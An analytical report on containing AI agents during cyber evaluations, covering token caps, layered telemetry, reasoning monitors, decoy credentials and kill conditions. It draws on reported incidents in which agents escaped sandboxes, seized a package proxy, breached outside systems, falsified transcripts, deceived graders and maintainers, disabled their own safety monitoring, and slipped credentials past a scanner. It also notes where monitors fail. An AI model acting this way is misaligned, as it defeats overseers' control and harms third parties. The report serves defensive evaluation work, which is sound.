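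These two findings may have a single cause. An agent that solves its task quickly submits the flag and stops, so it uses few tokens and has no reason to investigate the package proxy. An agent with an impossible task uses many tokens and eventually tries something else. Long runs and misconduct would then be correlated even if the length of a run did not itself cause misconduct.

OpenAI's comparison may be better, because OpenAI apparently set the allowances itself. If it ran the same tasks at every allowance level, task difficulty cannot explain the difference between levels. But OpenAI does not say whether the tasks were the same, or how many runs each rate is based on.

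If a larger allowance does cause more misconduct, it could do so in two ways. A longer run gives the agent more opportunities to come across the board, which a cap would reduce. More reasoning before each action may also make the agent more inventive, and a cap that only ends the run sooner would not change that. Timing also matters, because early in its run an agent that started on 11 July could find a busy board with working techniques on it.

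A controlled test could separate these effects, but nobody appears to have published one that treats a cap as a containment measure. Existing experiments on caps measure performance and cost. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, show how such a test might work. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the reported cause, and ran current models on both. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% without it. To test caps, an evaluator could give agents the same impossible task in a sealed copy of the environment, assign the caps at random and count how many agents probe the boundary.

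The closest thing to an experiment so far was unplanned. When a large fraction of OpenAI's agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, activity on the board fell sharply. The agents that stopped came from two batches with different starting times, so an identical time limit on each run does not explain why they stopped together. The fall in activity suggests that ending many runs at once can weaken a group of agents, though other things were changing over the same two days.

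The evidence from AISI's incident is weaker. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI's technical report found that the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions never reached the flag, partly because they ran out of tokens. The token cap evidently did not prevent the actions themselves. The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a diagram from the report that Willison reproduces. A one-day limit would have cut about the last ten hours, but OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access.

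### How risk grows with the number of runs

Suppose that each run has a probability p of producing an incident. The probability that it does not is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them all pass without an incident is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one incident is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this formula to the counts that Anthropic and AISI published.

| Count | Rate per run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one incident |
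|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6 of 141,006 runs | 0.0043% | 10,000 | 35% |
| Same runs, counted as 3 incidents | 0.0021% | 10,000 | 19% |
| AISI, 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% | 20 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 only, 9 of 43 runs | 20.9% | 20 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol only, 1 of 35 runs | 2.9% | 20 | 44% |

An evaluator who wanted to keep the chance below 1% could do about 236 runs at Anthropic's rate, but even one run would be too many at AISI's rate.

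The two figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show that AISI's evaluations were about 2,000 times as dangerous. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted unsanctioned actions on the internet, including failed attempts. All of AISI's runs had open internet access, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs included any in which Claude could have obtained it. AISI's runs also covered only two simulated networks, sometimes with a faulty prompt, while Anthropic's covered many different evaluations. The models differed too, and the last two rows of the table show how much that may matter.

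Both rates are uncertain. With only 122 runs, sampling error means AISI's rate could be between about 4.5% and 14%, and the chance for 20 runs between about 60% and 96%. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts that included a seventh run, so both the numerator and the denominator of its rate were incomplete. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* notes more generally that a report written after a successful attack does not show how many attempts came before it.

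The assumption that runs are independent is even worse, because runs that share a fault tend to go wrong together. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same model, scenario and victim, which is why the table also counts them as one incident.

Suppose that one evaluation in a hundred has an open firewall, and that half of the runs in such an evaluation attack an outsider. The chance of an incident in an evaluation of 1,000 runs is about 1%, because attacks happen only when the firewall is open. The formula gives 99%, because it uses the average rate of 0.5% per run. Cutting the evaluation to ten runs would leave the true chance almost unchanged, but would reduce the number of attacks when the firewall is open from about 500 to about five.

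When agents can communicate, p no longer stays fixed, because one agent's discovery raises the chance that every other agent will cross the boundary. Within a few hours of the first post on OpenAI's message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Each additional run in such a group may find a way out itself, and it can also use or improve what others have found. A rate measured in 20 separate runs could therefore be far too low for 10,000 runs that share a server.

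### What a low cap hides

A cap low enough to reduce the risk substantially may also make a dangerous model look harmless. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, performance rose with the token allowance and was still improving at the maximum of 100 million tokens per attempt, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). An evaluator who had stopped at five million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker with enough money to continue could do with the model.

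The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a well-defended network, a model making a long, noisy attempt might lose access before it could use a large token allowance, so extra tokens may help less there than AISI's result implies.

Research on other kinds of task supports the general point. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, agents solved between 63.0% and 82.4% of coding problems, depending on the cap. Earlier work suggested that raising an agent's budget was unlikely to help much, but that may be true only when the original budget is already generous.

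When a run reaches the cap, a low score can also reflect poor planning. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable programs or small models, giving them five million tokens per attempt. Many runs used up the budget. When the researchers let such runs continue, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short for reasons other than the budget. An evaluator should therefore publish the cap and the share of failed runs that reached it. If nearly all the failed runs reached the cap, the score is best read as a minimum estimate of the agent's ability.

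Many agents in OpenAI's July evaluation obtained the correct flag by cheating, then spent days, and the rest of their token allowance, trying to deceive a check that OpenAI was not using. A smaller allowance would have lost little information in those runs.

### Raising the budget in stages

An evaluator can raise the token limit in stages instead of giving every agent the largest allowance from the start. The first stage might be 20 runs of one million tokens each. The evaluator would then read the transcripts and network records, and raise the limit to ten million only if no agent had probed the boundary or used a shared service in an unexpected way. Tasks that agents had already solved would need no more runs. A third stage might allow 100 million tokens, with only a few agents running at once.

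The evaluator can resume the earlier runs or start new ones. Resuming uses less compute and shows what the same agent does with more time, but it preserves any access the agent has gained unnoticed. Starting again in a clean sandbox removes that access but also discards the agent's legitimate progress. For a model nobody has tested before, a clean start seems worth the extra compute.

A first stage without incidents is only weak evidence that the next will be safe. Wang and colleagues calculate that after 30 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 11% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, another 20 runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one incident. These figures assume that behaviour stays the same as the allowance grows, but OpenAI's agents turned to forbidden methods more often as they worked longer. The review after each stage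 therefore has to look for early signs of an attack, such as an agent mapping the network, as well as completed attacks.

Reviewing long transcripts takes time, but evaluators can reduce the work by reserving the largest budgets for the tasks that need them. In ExploitGym, those would include many of the 198 unsolved tasks, which are also the most likely to lead to trouble. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because solving one would show a new capability. After checking that each task has a solution, evaluators could run them last, a few at a time and without a shared server. In its published plan of action, OpenAI sets no cap on tokens, time or parallel runs, and does not say whether the hardest tasks will get different treatment.

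## Recording and monitoring what the model does

Agents controlled OpenAI's package proxy for nine days before staff discovered it, and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders over an open connection for months. Telemetry should shorten such delays. It consists of the records of network traffic, system events and model activity that evaluators collect during a run. Both evaluators already had useful records, but nobody had read Anthropic's closely enough, and OpenAI's staff underestimated what they found in theirs.

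### Four layers of telemetry

Each layer of logging records only part of what an agent does, and some kinds of misconduct appear in only one layer. When an agent installs a software package, for example, the firewall records when the sandbox connected to the package server and how much data they exchanged. The server's identity log records which credential the request used and whether the server accepted it. A sensor on the host records that a process started and wrote some files. The harness records the command in the transcript, after the reasoning that led to it.

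| Layer | An event it reveals | An event it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network flows | A sandbox sending data through Tor | A forbidden request that the package proxy makes for the agent, which resembles the proxy's normal traffic |
| Identity and cloud events | A new administrator account, or a role making calls it has never made before | A login at an outside company, which only that company records |
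| Host events | A sandboxed process gaining administrator rights over the machine | A deceptive message to a stranger, sent with an ordinary program |
| Transcript, with written reasoning | An agent noting that its target is out of scope and carrying on | What a background program does after the command that started it |

Flow records contain addresses, times and volumes, and encryption usually hides the content of the traffic. AISI's network records could therefore show that a sandbox had contacted GitHub, which was allowed. They could not show that the agent was creating false identities there, but the transcript did.

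OpenAI's monitoring may have been weakest on its host machines. Two agents took over the virtual machines containing their sandboxes on 9 July, but OpenAI's technical report mentions no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is now adding sensors to its hosts to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges.

Investigators can combine the layers only if every record includes the run's name and an accurate time. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those within the available time and computing power, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. A harness could have recorded the time next to each command with almost no extra work, which would have avoided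 the problem.

### What raised the alarm

OpenAI's monitoring raised three significant alerts. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries numbered entry points on other machines to see which services respond. The second alert came on 5 July, after agents overloaded the package proxy until it stopped working. The third, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for unusual identity-related calls by roles connected with the proxy.

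The attack on Hugging Face triggered none of the three alerts. OpenAI says the activity behind the last one was not part of that attack, which had ended six days earlier. Staff found the connection to Hugging Face only because they investigated a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. Much of the damage to those systems came after the alert. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and gained control of a host at 15:59, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

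AISI was quicker but also depended on luck. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers through Tor, which, according to AISI, the agent was using to try to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had found a less conspicuous way round them, the alert might have come later or not at all. Within minutes of the alert, the team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity, and they soon found the malicious change it had proposed. They used the network record to identify which machine to look at and the record of the agent's actions to work out what was wrong.

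Anthropic had no alarm for such incidents and found its first three by searching old transcripts, about three months after the earliest one. By contrast, according to Anthropic, the Python package registry's own security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package about an hour after the model published it. The registry checks for malware because it expects strangers to upload it. Anthropic had a transcript in which the model discussed whether its plan was a real attack, but no one was reading it at the time.

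The alerts at OpenAI and AISI all came from side effects such as scanning, heavy load, odd identity calls and anonymised traffic. An agent that worked slowly and used only permitted sites might not have triggered any of these alerts.

### Recording an event and recognising it

To recognise an event, a person or program has to compare the record with what should have happened and determine why the difference matters. In Anthropic's incidents, this comparison did not happen until July. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

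The alert of 27 June is a harder case because OpenAI's staff did investigate it. They found that ExploitGym agents were using the proxy as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines, and still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but staff may have thought the test was working normally, since a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce scans and attacks. The investigators evidently did not pass on enough of what they knew, because incident response leaders still did not understand the message board more than a week later.

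Evidence was also accumulating on the proxy. When OpenAI copied the storage area behind the main message board on 20 July, it contained about 20 million entries, including roughly 1.2 million messages or pieces of files that agents had shared. Wijk and colleagues thought that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package server. This was an impression from an initial inspection, and GPT-5.6 Sol had selected the sample for a related estimate. Even if the true share was several times higher, a staff member who opened the storage area during the attack would probably have seen that something was badly wrong.

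Evaluators can recognise a problem more easily if they write down beforehand what a run may do. If a sandbox should be offline, any reply from a public address is a fault, whatever the agent intended. An alert on that rule could have fired at the first such reply in Irregular's environment, months before Anthropic's review. The alert needs no AI system and produces few false alarms.

Simple rules are less useful where the agent is allowed to use a site. AISI's agents could visit GitHub, so a monitor would have had to distinguish downloading a tool from deceiving a maintainer. Flagging every action that looked like an attack would not have worked either, because an agent has to carry out attacks to succeed in a cyber evaluation. The monitor therefore has to check whether the target is in scope. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

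### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent with administrator rights over a machine can change the logs stored there or stop the program that writes them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had the credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's chronology suggests that at 17:11 that day, before staff began stopping the runs, agents deleted the containers and storage they had created in its cloud. An investigator who inspected only what was left would have missed them.

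The add-only storage that suits transcripts should therefore hold the other three layers too. It should be in a separate account and receive each event immediately. Sensors that monitor the sandbox should run outside it. If each record has a sequence number, investigators can see when some are missing. Each sensor should also report at regular intervals that it is working, so that staff get an alert when it stops.

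The records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed did not meet this standard. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had been reset during the runs, and some seemed to end early. The reviewers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI copied the board only after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. Regular copies kept in a separate account would have let the reviewers check.

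Separate storage protects a record after the harness has written it, but doesn't guarantee that the record is accurate. The harness writes down whatever output the sandbox returns, and an agent in control of the sandbox may be able to return false output. The only way to detect false output reliably is to compare the transcript with something the agent does not control, such as the firewall's records.

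Wijk and colleagues found falsified parts in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, which came from OpenAI. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors read. The reviewers guess that a model checking the agents' solutions would have read transcripts like the ones they reviewed. If they are right, their finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement.

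Both could still be true if OpenAI meant that no agent changed the stored logs afterwards. The reviewers also found no case in which an agent succeeded in doing so, and an unaltered log can still contain output that was false when the harness recorded it. Alternatively, OpenAI's monitors may read a separate record that the agents did not affect. OpenAI does not say which logs it means, so the published accounts do not settle the question.

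Until OpenAI clarifies this, evaluators should assume that an agent can falsify a transcript without leaving obvious signs. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were easy to spot once they looked at them, but their automated scan missed several, including some by the agent that started the message board. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

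The model's written reasoning is the only one of these records that may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that one language model could catch another's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, which often contained explicit statements of intent, sometimes as blunt as "Let's hack". Before July 2026, OpenAI used such monitors mainly on employees' use of coding agents. It was not running its misalignment monitors on the cyber evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident began.

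OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a much larger system with four stages. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the full transcript and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a final stage decides whether to alert a person after comparing the transcript with network logs and other telemetry, which is the check most likely to expose a falsified transcript.

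For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), every evaluation and every other setting where the model uses tools. An outside evaluator would struggle to copy the whole system, because someone who uses a model through an API can't run probes on its internal activity and may receive only a summary of its reasoning.

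According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer checks frontier training runs and internal coding work at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks of both at least every 30 minutes. The agents that took over the package proxy in June created their administrator accounts within 22 minutes, so even a 30-minute interval may be too long for the fastest attacks.

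### Would the monitor have caught the July attack?

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's later figures from a replay of the recorded activity, in which the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

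The monitor would plausibly have noticed something, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking systems outside their scope. Wijk and colleagues found that agents trying to hide their actions from the scorer did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

But OpenAI ran the replay itself, after it knew what had happened, and nobody has published an independent check. By then OpenAI had spent weeks studying these agents, and it says hindsight had made its searches better at finding this type of behaviour. If any of that work influenced the monitor, the replay partly tested it on an example its designers had already seen. The August report also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every long cyber run would have passed the same test.

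Agents first reached the public internet through the rebuilt proxy at 00:06 on 8 July and first read internal files from Hugging Face's production server at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after the first event would have given 76 hours' warning. OpenAI's figure is only "more than 30 hours", so the company may be counting from a later event, perhaps the takeover of a virtual machine on 9 July. In that case, agents would already have had internet access for more than a day when the alert arrived.

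Paging staff early would also have helped only if they had acted on the alert, and the response on 27 June gives little reason to think they would have. OpenAI has since changed its rules for responders.

A real incident in September provides better evidence, because OpenAI could not have tuned its monitors to it in advance. A DNS misconfiguration let a model in a training run reach the internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. However, this is only one case, and it doesn't show how many breaches the monitors missed. OpenAI also tests the system with simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat it), which could eventually give a better estimate.

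The monitor may also work less well on newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The replay used reasoning from the July models, so its result may not hold for a model whose written reasoning reveals less. Activation probes might help because they don't depend on what the model writes, but OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

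Training can make this problem worse. In OpenAI's 2025 research, penalising a model for bad thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the model learned to hide its intentions. The company therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. Its plan after the July incident includes more reward models (models that score behaviour during training) to discourage misaligned actions, but the August report does not say whether these will read the reasoning. If they do, they could gradually make the monitors less useful.

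### The cost of false alarms

Real incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 runs out of 100,000 attack an outsider, and that a monitor detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It will raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, staff will need about 250 hours.

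A second reviewer reduces the false alerts to a manageable number. If it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, staff will receive about 8 correct alerts and 10 false ones, but the two stages together will miss about two of the ten attacks, compared with one for the first stage alone. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer isn't misled by the same harmless runs as the first, which may be optimistic if both are similar models reading the same transcript.

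According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's system allows some false alarms from its probes so that they miss less, and later stages use more computing power on the remaining cases. OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. Activity from frontier training runs and internal coding work skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate what the probes miss. A single bad run has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so the sample offers little protection against one. It is much more likely to include at least one run from a large group. If the probes missed 50 misbehaving agents and OpenAI sampled each transcript independently, the chance that at least one reached the reviewer would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

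A language model used as a reviewer can also misjudge a transcript that contains the relevant evidence. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with an innocuous description. The model they used to review the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When they asked a second instance to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the written scope of the test and asking whether each action falls within it, so that the review relies less on the agent's own account.

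### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that opens nothing. No legitimate program has a reason to use it, so an attempt to log in with it is strong evidence that something is wrong. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment but does not describe them.

The login server could alert staff when anyone tries to log in with a decoy. If the launcher places a different decoy near each run, staff can tell which run it came from. The decoy must be outside the task's scope, for example on the host's disk or in the package server's settings. Capture-the-flag exercises often require the agent to find passwords, so a decoy inside the simulated network would raise an alarm when the agent performed well. The agent could also waste its budget on the decoy and score lower.

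Decoy credentials would probably have worked against some of the July agents. The agent that shared the 14 Hugging Face credentials had tested them first, so it would probably have tested a decoy too. But a decoy raises the alarm only when someone uses it. An agent that copied the whole secrets store on 19 July would already have had all the real credentials before it tried the decoy.

Decoys may become less effective as models learn to expect them. A model could avoid any credential that looks too convenient. Worse, it could decide that a real credential is another decoy and therefore harmless to use. Several of Anthropic's models have already reasoned that real systems were part of an exercise.

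### Logs that contain secrets and working exploits

Complete records are dangerous to keep. OpenAI's message board held live Hugging Face credentials and methods for attacking real systems, so every copy of the board contained them. A transcript can also hold personal data that an agent took from a victim. Anyone who steals these records gets the results of the attack without repeating it.

Monitoring exposes the records to more people and programs. A transcript may contain text designed to influence a model that reads it. OpenAI says some of its agents printed output intended to mislead the automated grader. A reviewing model should therefore have no internet access, no permission to change the records, and only the credentials it needs to read them.

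It is sensible to keep two versions of the record. The evaluator encrypts the original, gives access to only a few named investigators and logs each time someone opens it. Analysts and most automated monitors use a redacted copy, in which software has replaced every credential it recognises with a label. If the same credential always gets the same label, analysts can still follow it from one run to another. Automatic redaction will miss unusual secrets and some exploits, so the redacted copy also needs protection.

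Transcripts need stricter handling when they are to be published. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published its Python package, but said it could not yet release the others without exposing the organisations affected. When transcripts are withheld, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's account or on reviewers it has given access.

Deleting the secrets would solve the storage problem but could hamper an investigation. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations partly by matching credentials that OpenAI's staff had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. They could not have made that match from a redacted copy alone.

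## Ending a run automatically

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and advised that the evaluation could continue. With a kill condition, staff decide what should end a run before it starts, when they have no results to lose by stopping. A kill condition can also end the run within seconds. But it responds only to events that staff thought to list, and ending a run doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

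### What happens when a condition fires

Suppose an agent in an offline evaluation issues a command that would contact a public address. The harness sends each command to a monitor before executing it. The monitor finds that the address is outside the written scope and signals the harness to block the command. Blocking comes first because the later steps take time and a single request could do harm.

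The run then has to stop in two places. The broker refuses further calls to the model, so the agent can't issue new commands. The launcher freezes the sandbox, because a script the agent started earlier would keep running without the model. Freezing the sandbox instead of shutting it down preserves the contents of its memory, which may include stolen keys.

Next, the firewall drops all traffic from the sandbox, in case the freeze fails. The servers that issued the run's credentials revoke them, in case the agent has already passed them on. The launcher copies the sandbox's memory and disk to the separate account that holds the telemetry. Finally, the person on call receives the run's name, the condition that fired and the result of each step.

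It is safer to send a first version of that alert at the start, since a later step may fail. OpenAI had such a failure on 20 September, in the training run that reached the internet through a DNS misconfiguration. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. The run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

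If staff thought the automatic stop had worked, they had little reason to hurry. The launcher should therefore check from outside the sandbox that it is sending no traffic and that the model is producing no output for the run. If either continues, the launcher should alert staff again.

### How much to stop

Blocking a single action disrupts a run the least, but it works badly against a persistent agent. If the run continues, the agent has learned which route to avoid and can try others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for days. When a scanner blocked one of its commands because it contained a credential, the model found a way to get the credential past the scanner, and its reasoning explicitly gave this as the purpose. The ExploitGym agent that got round OpenAI's firewall on 9 July was similarly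 persistent.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews the session and can let the model continue if the monitor was wrong. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. In an unattended evaluation, ending the run is usually better than pausing it.

Ending one run is enough only if the other runs are separate from it. On OpenAI's message board, hundreds of agents could read what one had found, so ending that agent's run would not have removed its findings. Runs of the same task also tend to share faults, so if one sandbox has an open internet connection, the others probably do too. In either case the evaluator should stop every run of the task, as AISI did on 28 July. OpenAI eventually went further with ExploitGym, blocking new launches and removing it from its index of evaluations.

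Sometimes a model causes the same problem across different tasks, and a company can't stop the model quickly unless it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI's agents had misused the proxy in ordinary training runs weeks before ExploitGym was involved. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the prototype's family of models, and had locked the weights away. But OpenAI says all training and output from the prototype itself ended on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic.

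Bills in the US Congress that would require a "kill switch" for dangerous AI systems face the same difficulty. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run across many data centres and the developer may not control all of them. An unreleased model under evaluation should be easier to stop, since it probably runs in far fewer places.

Stopping all use of a model disrupts research. After the July breach, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Four weeks later, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The shutdown may also have hampered the investigation, because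 the outside reviewers could not query the prototype.

An evaluator can tolerate fewer false alarms when a stop affects more runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and those runs are of typical length, ending them automatically wastes only about 1% of the computing budget. The evaluator can repeat them, and staff do not have to check every flagged run. An evaluator can therefore let a monitor that is fairly prone to false alarms end single runs, and alert staff immediately only for more serious conditions. Using the same monitor to shut down the whole model would be unworkable because each false alarm would stop every run.

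Automatic stops can also distort the score. The agents that probe their surroundings most may be the most capable ones, so an evaluator who counts their runs as failures will underestimate the model. Leaving those runs out without saying so is no better. The evaluator should publish the number of runs that were stopped automatically and how far the agents had got.

### Kill conditions for an exploit evaluation

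The conditions below are for a hypothetical evaluation in which each agent has its own virtual machine, a target to attack and a read-only package store. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Condition | Trigger | Automatic action | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connection | Any reply from a public address other than the model's API | Cut the network and end every run of the task | The operating system checking for updates |
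| Decoy credential | Any attempt to log in with it | End the run, revoke its credentials and isolate its host | A security scanner testing passwords it has found |
| Breached cap | Usage more than 5% beyond the limit on tokens or time | End the run and everything it started | Usage records that arrive twice |
| Loss of telemetry | A sensor misses two regular reports in a row | Freeze the run, and end it if reports don't resume within a minute | A sensor crash or a brief network fault |
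| New privileges | A sandboxed process gains administrator rights on the host | Isolate the host and end every run on it | Maintenance by staff |
| Contact between runs | An agent reads something that another run wrote | Freeze the shared server and end every run of the task | Files left over from a harmless trial run |
| Action outside the scope | The monitor judges that the next command has a forbidden target | Block the command and end the run | A fictional target with a real company's name |
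| Broken target | The target doesn't respond for ten minutes | End the run without a penalty | A target restarting slowly after a legitimate attack crashed it |
| No decision | Nobody has ruled on a severe alert within ten minutes | End every run of the task | A fault in the paging system |

Some of these false alarms are useful. An update check that gets an outside reply proves that the sandbox can reach the internet, even though the agent didn't cause the check.

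Reaching a cap is normal, and the harness then ends the run in the usual way. Usage well beyond the cap means that the limit isn't working or that the agent has started something the harness can't stop. Either is a reason to end the run and look for the cause.

Loss of telemetry may be the most important condition, since most of the others can't be detected once an agent disables the sensors. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents switched off the system monitoring them for misbehaviour (Moon, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, 2026). The program that counts missed reports therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

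Only the row on actions outside the scope clearly needs an AI system to judge whether the rule has been broken. The rest are fixed rules that ordinary software can check, so they take little computation and leave little room for dispute. The row on broken targets comes from the Irregular incident, in which the target shut down and Anthropic's model searched for another. Ending that run when the target disappeared would have prevented the break-in, whatever the model was inclined to do.

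### The decision of 27 June and the stop in July

The alert on 27 June was correct, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents misusing the package proxy. They apparently had no rule that such behaviour ends a run.

A stop on 27 June would have been too late to prevent the takeover of the proxy, because agents had created two administrator accounts on it the evening before. But they are not known to have run their own code on the server until 04:55 UTC on 29 June. Ending the runs, and any others using the same accounts, would probably have prevented this and the overload on 4 July. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents used a different flaw. The main benefit of a stop might have been to give investigators a week to find out what the message board was for.

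OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day after the rebuilt proxy went into service, and agents reached the public internet soon after midnight. Staff had repaired the route they knew about, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand the message board. Restarting a run should arguably require stronger evidence than stopping one, because a mistaken stop only delays the work. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It was more cautious after the September incident, pausing training of its most capable models and resuming on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

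The next stop came on 19 July. The alert arrived at 12:03, and staff began ending the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems in those five and a half hours. At 17:00, one agent replaced the programs through which other agents connected to its test target, which gave it control of part of the evaluation. Staff had fully blocked new launches by 20 July.

A kill condition might have saved most of those hours, but it would have needed a usable trigger. The alert concerned unusual behaviour by roles connected with the proxy, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. Since agents could use the proxy without identifying themselves, software could not easily have determined which runs were responsible. It could have cut off the proxy, but that would have interrupted everyone else who used it.

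AISI was much faster. After its staff found the malicious change on GitHub on 28 July, AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

| Alert | Response | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Staff investigated and let the evaluation continue | No stop |
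| OpenAI, 19 July | Staff began ending ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| AISI, 28 July | Staff ended all runs and isolated the machines | Within 1 hour |
| OpenAI, 20 September (training run) | The automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand | About 2.5 hours |

The comparison somewhat overstates how well AISI did. AISI had 122 runs to deal with, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a malicious proposal on a public website is easier to recognise than odd calls between internal services. AISI's agents had also been acting outside their scope since 25 July, so the activity lasted up to three days, and the hour covers only the last part of it. Even so, AISI's staff stopped everything before they fully understood what was happening, which OpenAI's staff had not done in June.

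### New rules for stopping

In August, Anthropic described a classifier that can end a run without waiting for a human. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the harness executes it, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to use a similar monitor, which may be an AI model or a set of rules. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and if a run goes outside that scope, it should alert a human and end the exercise.

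Applying the word "aggressively" is probably the hard part, because the classifier has to distinguish attacks on the target from attacks on the sandbox around it. Where both use the same techniques, the classifier will need the addresses of each.

Anthropic uses a modified version in its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. If every flagged attempt lowered the model's reward, training could teach it to escape unnoticed rather than not to escape. This is less of a concern in evaluations, which don't change the model's weights, but a company that later trains on the transcripts could reintroduce the problem.

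OpenAI's August rules leave more decisions to people. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as generating the output being monitored.

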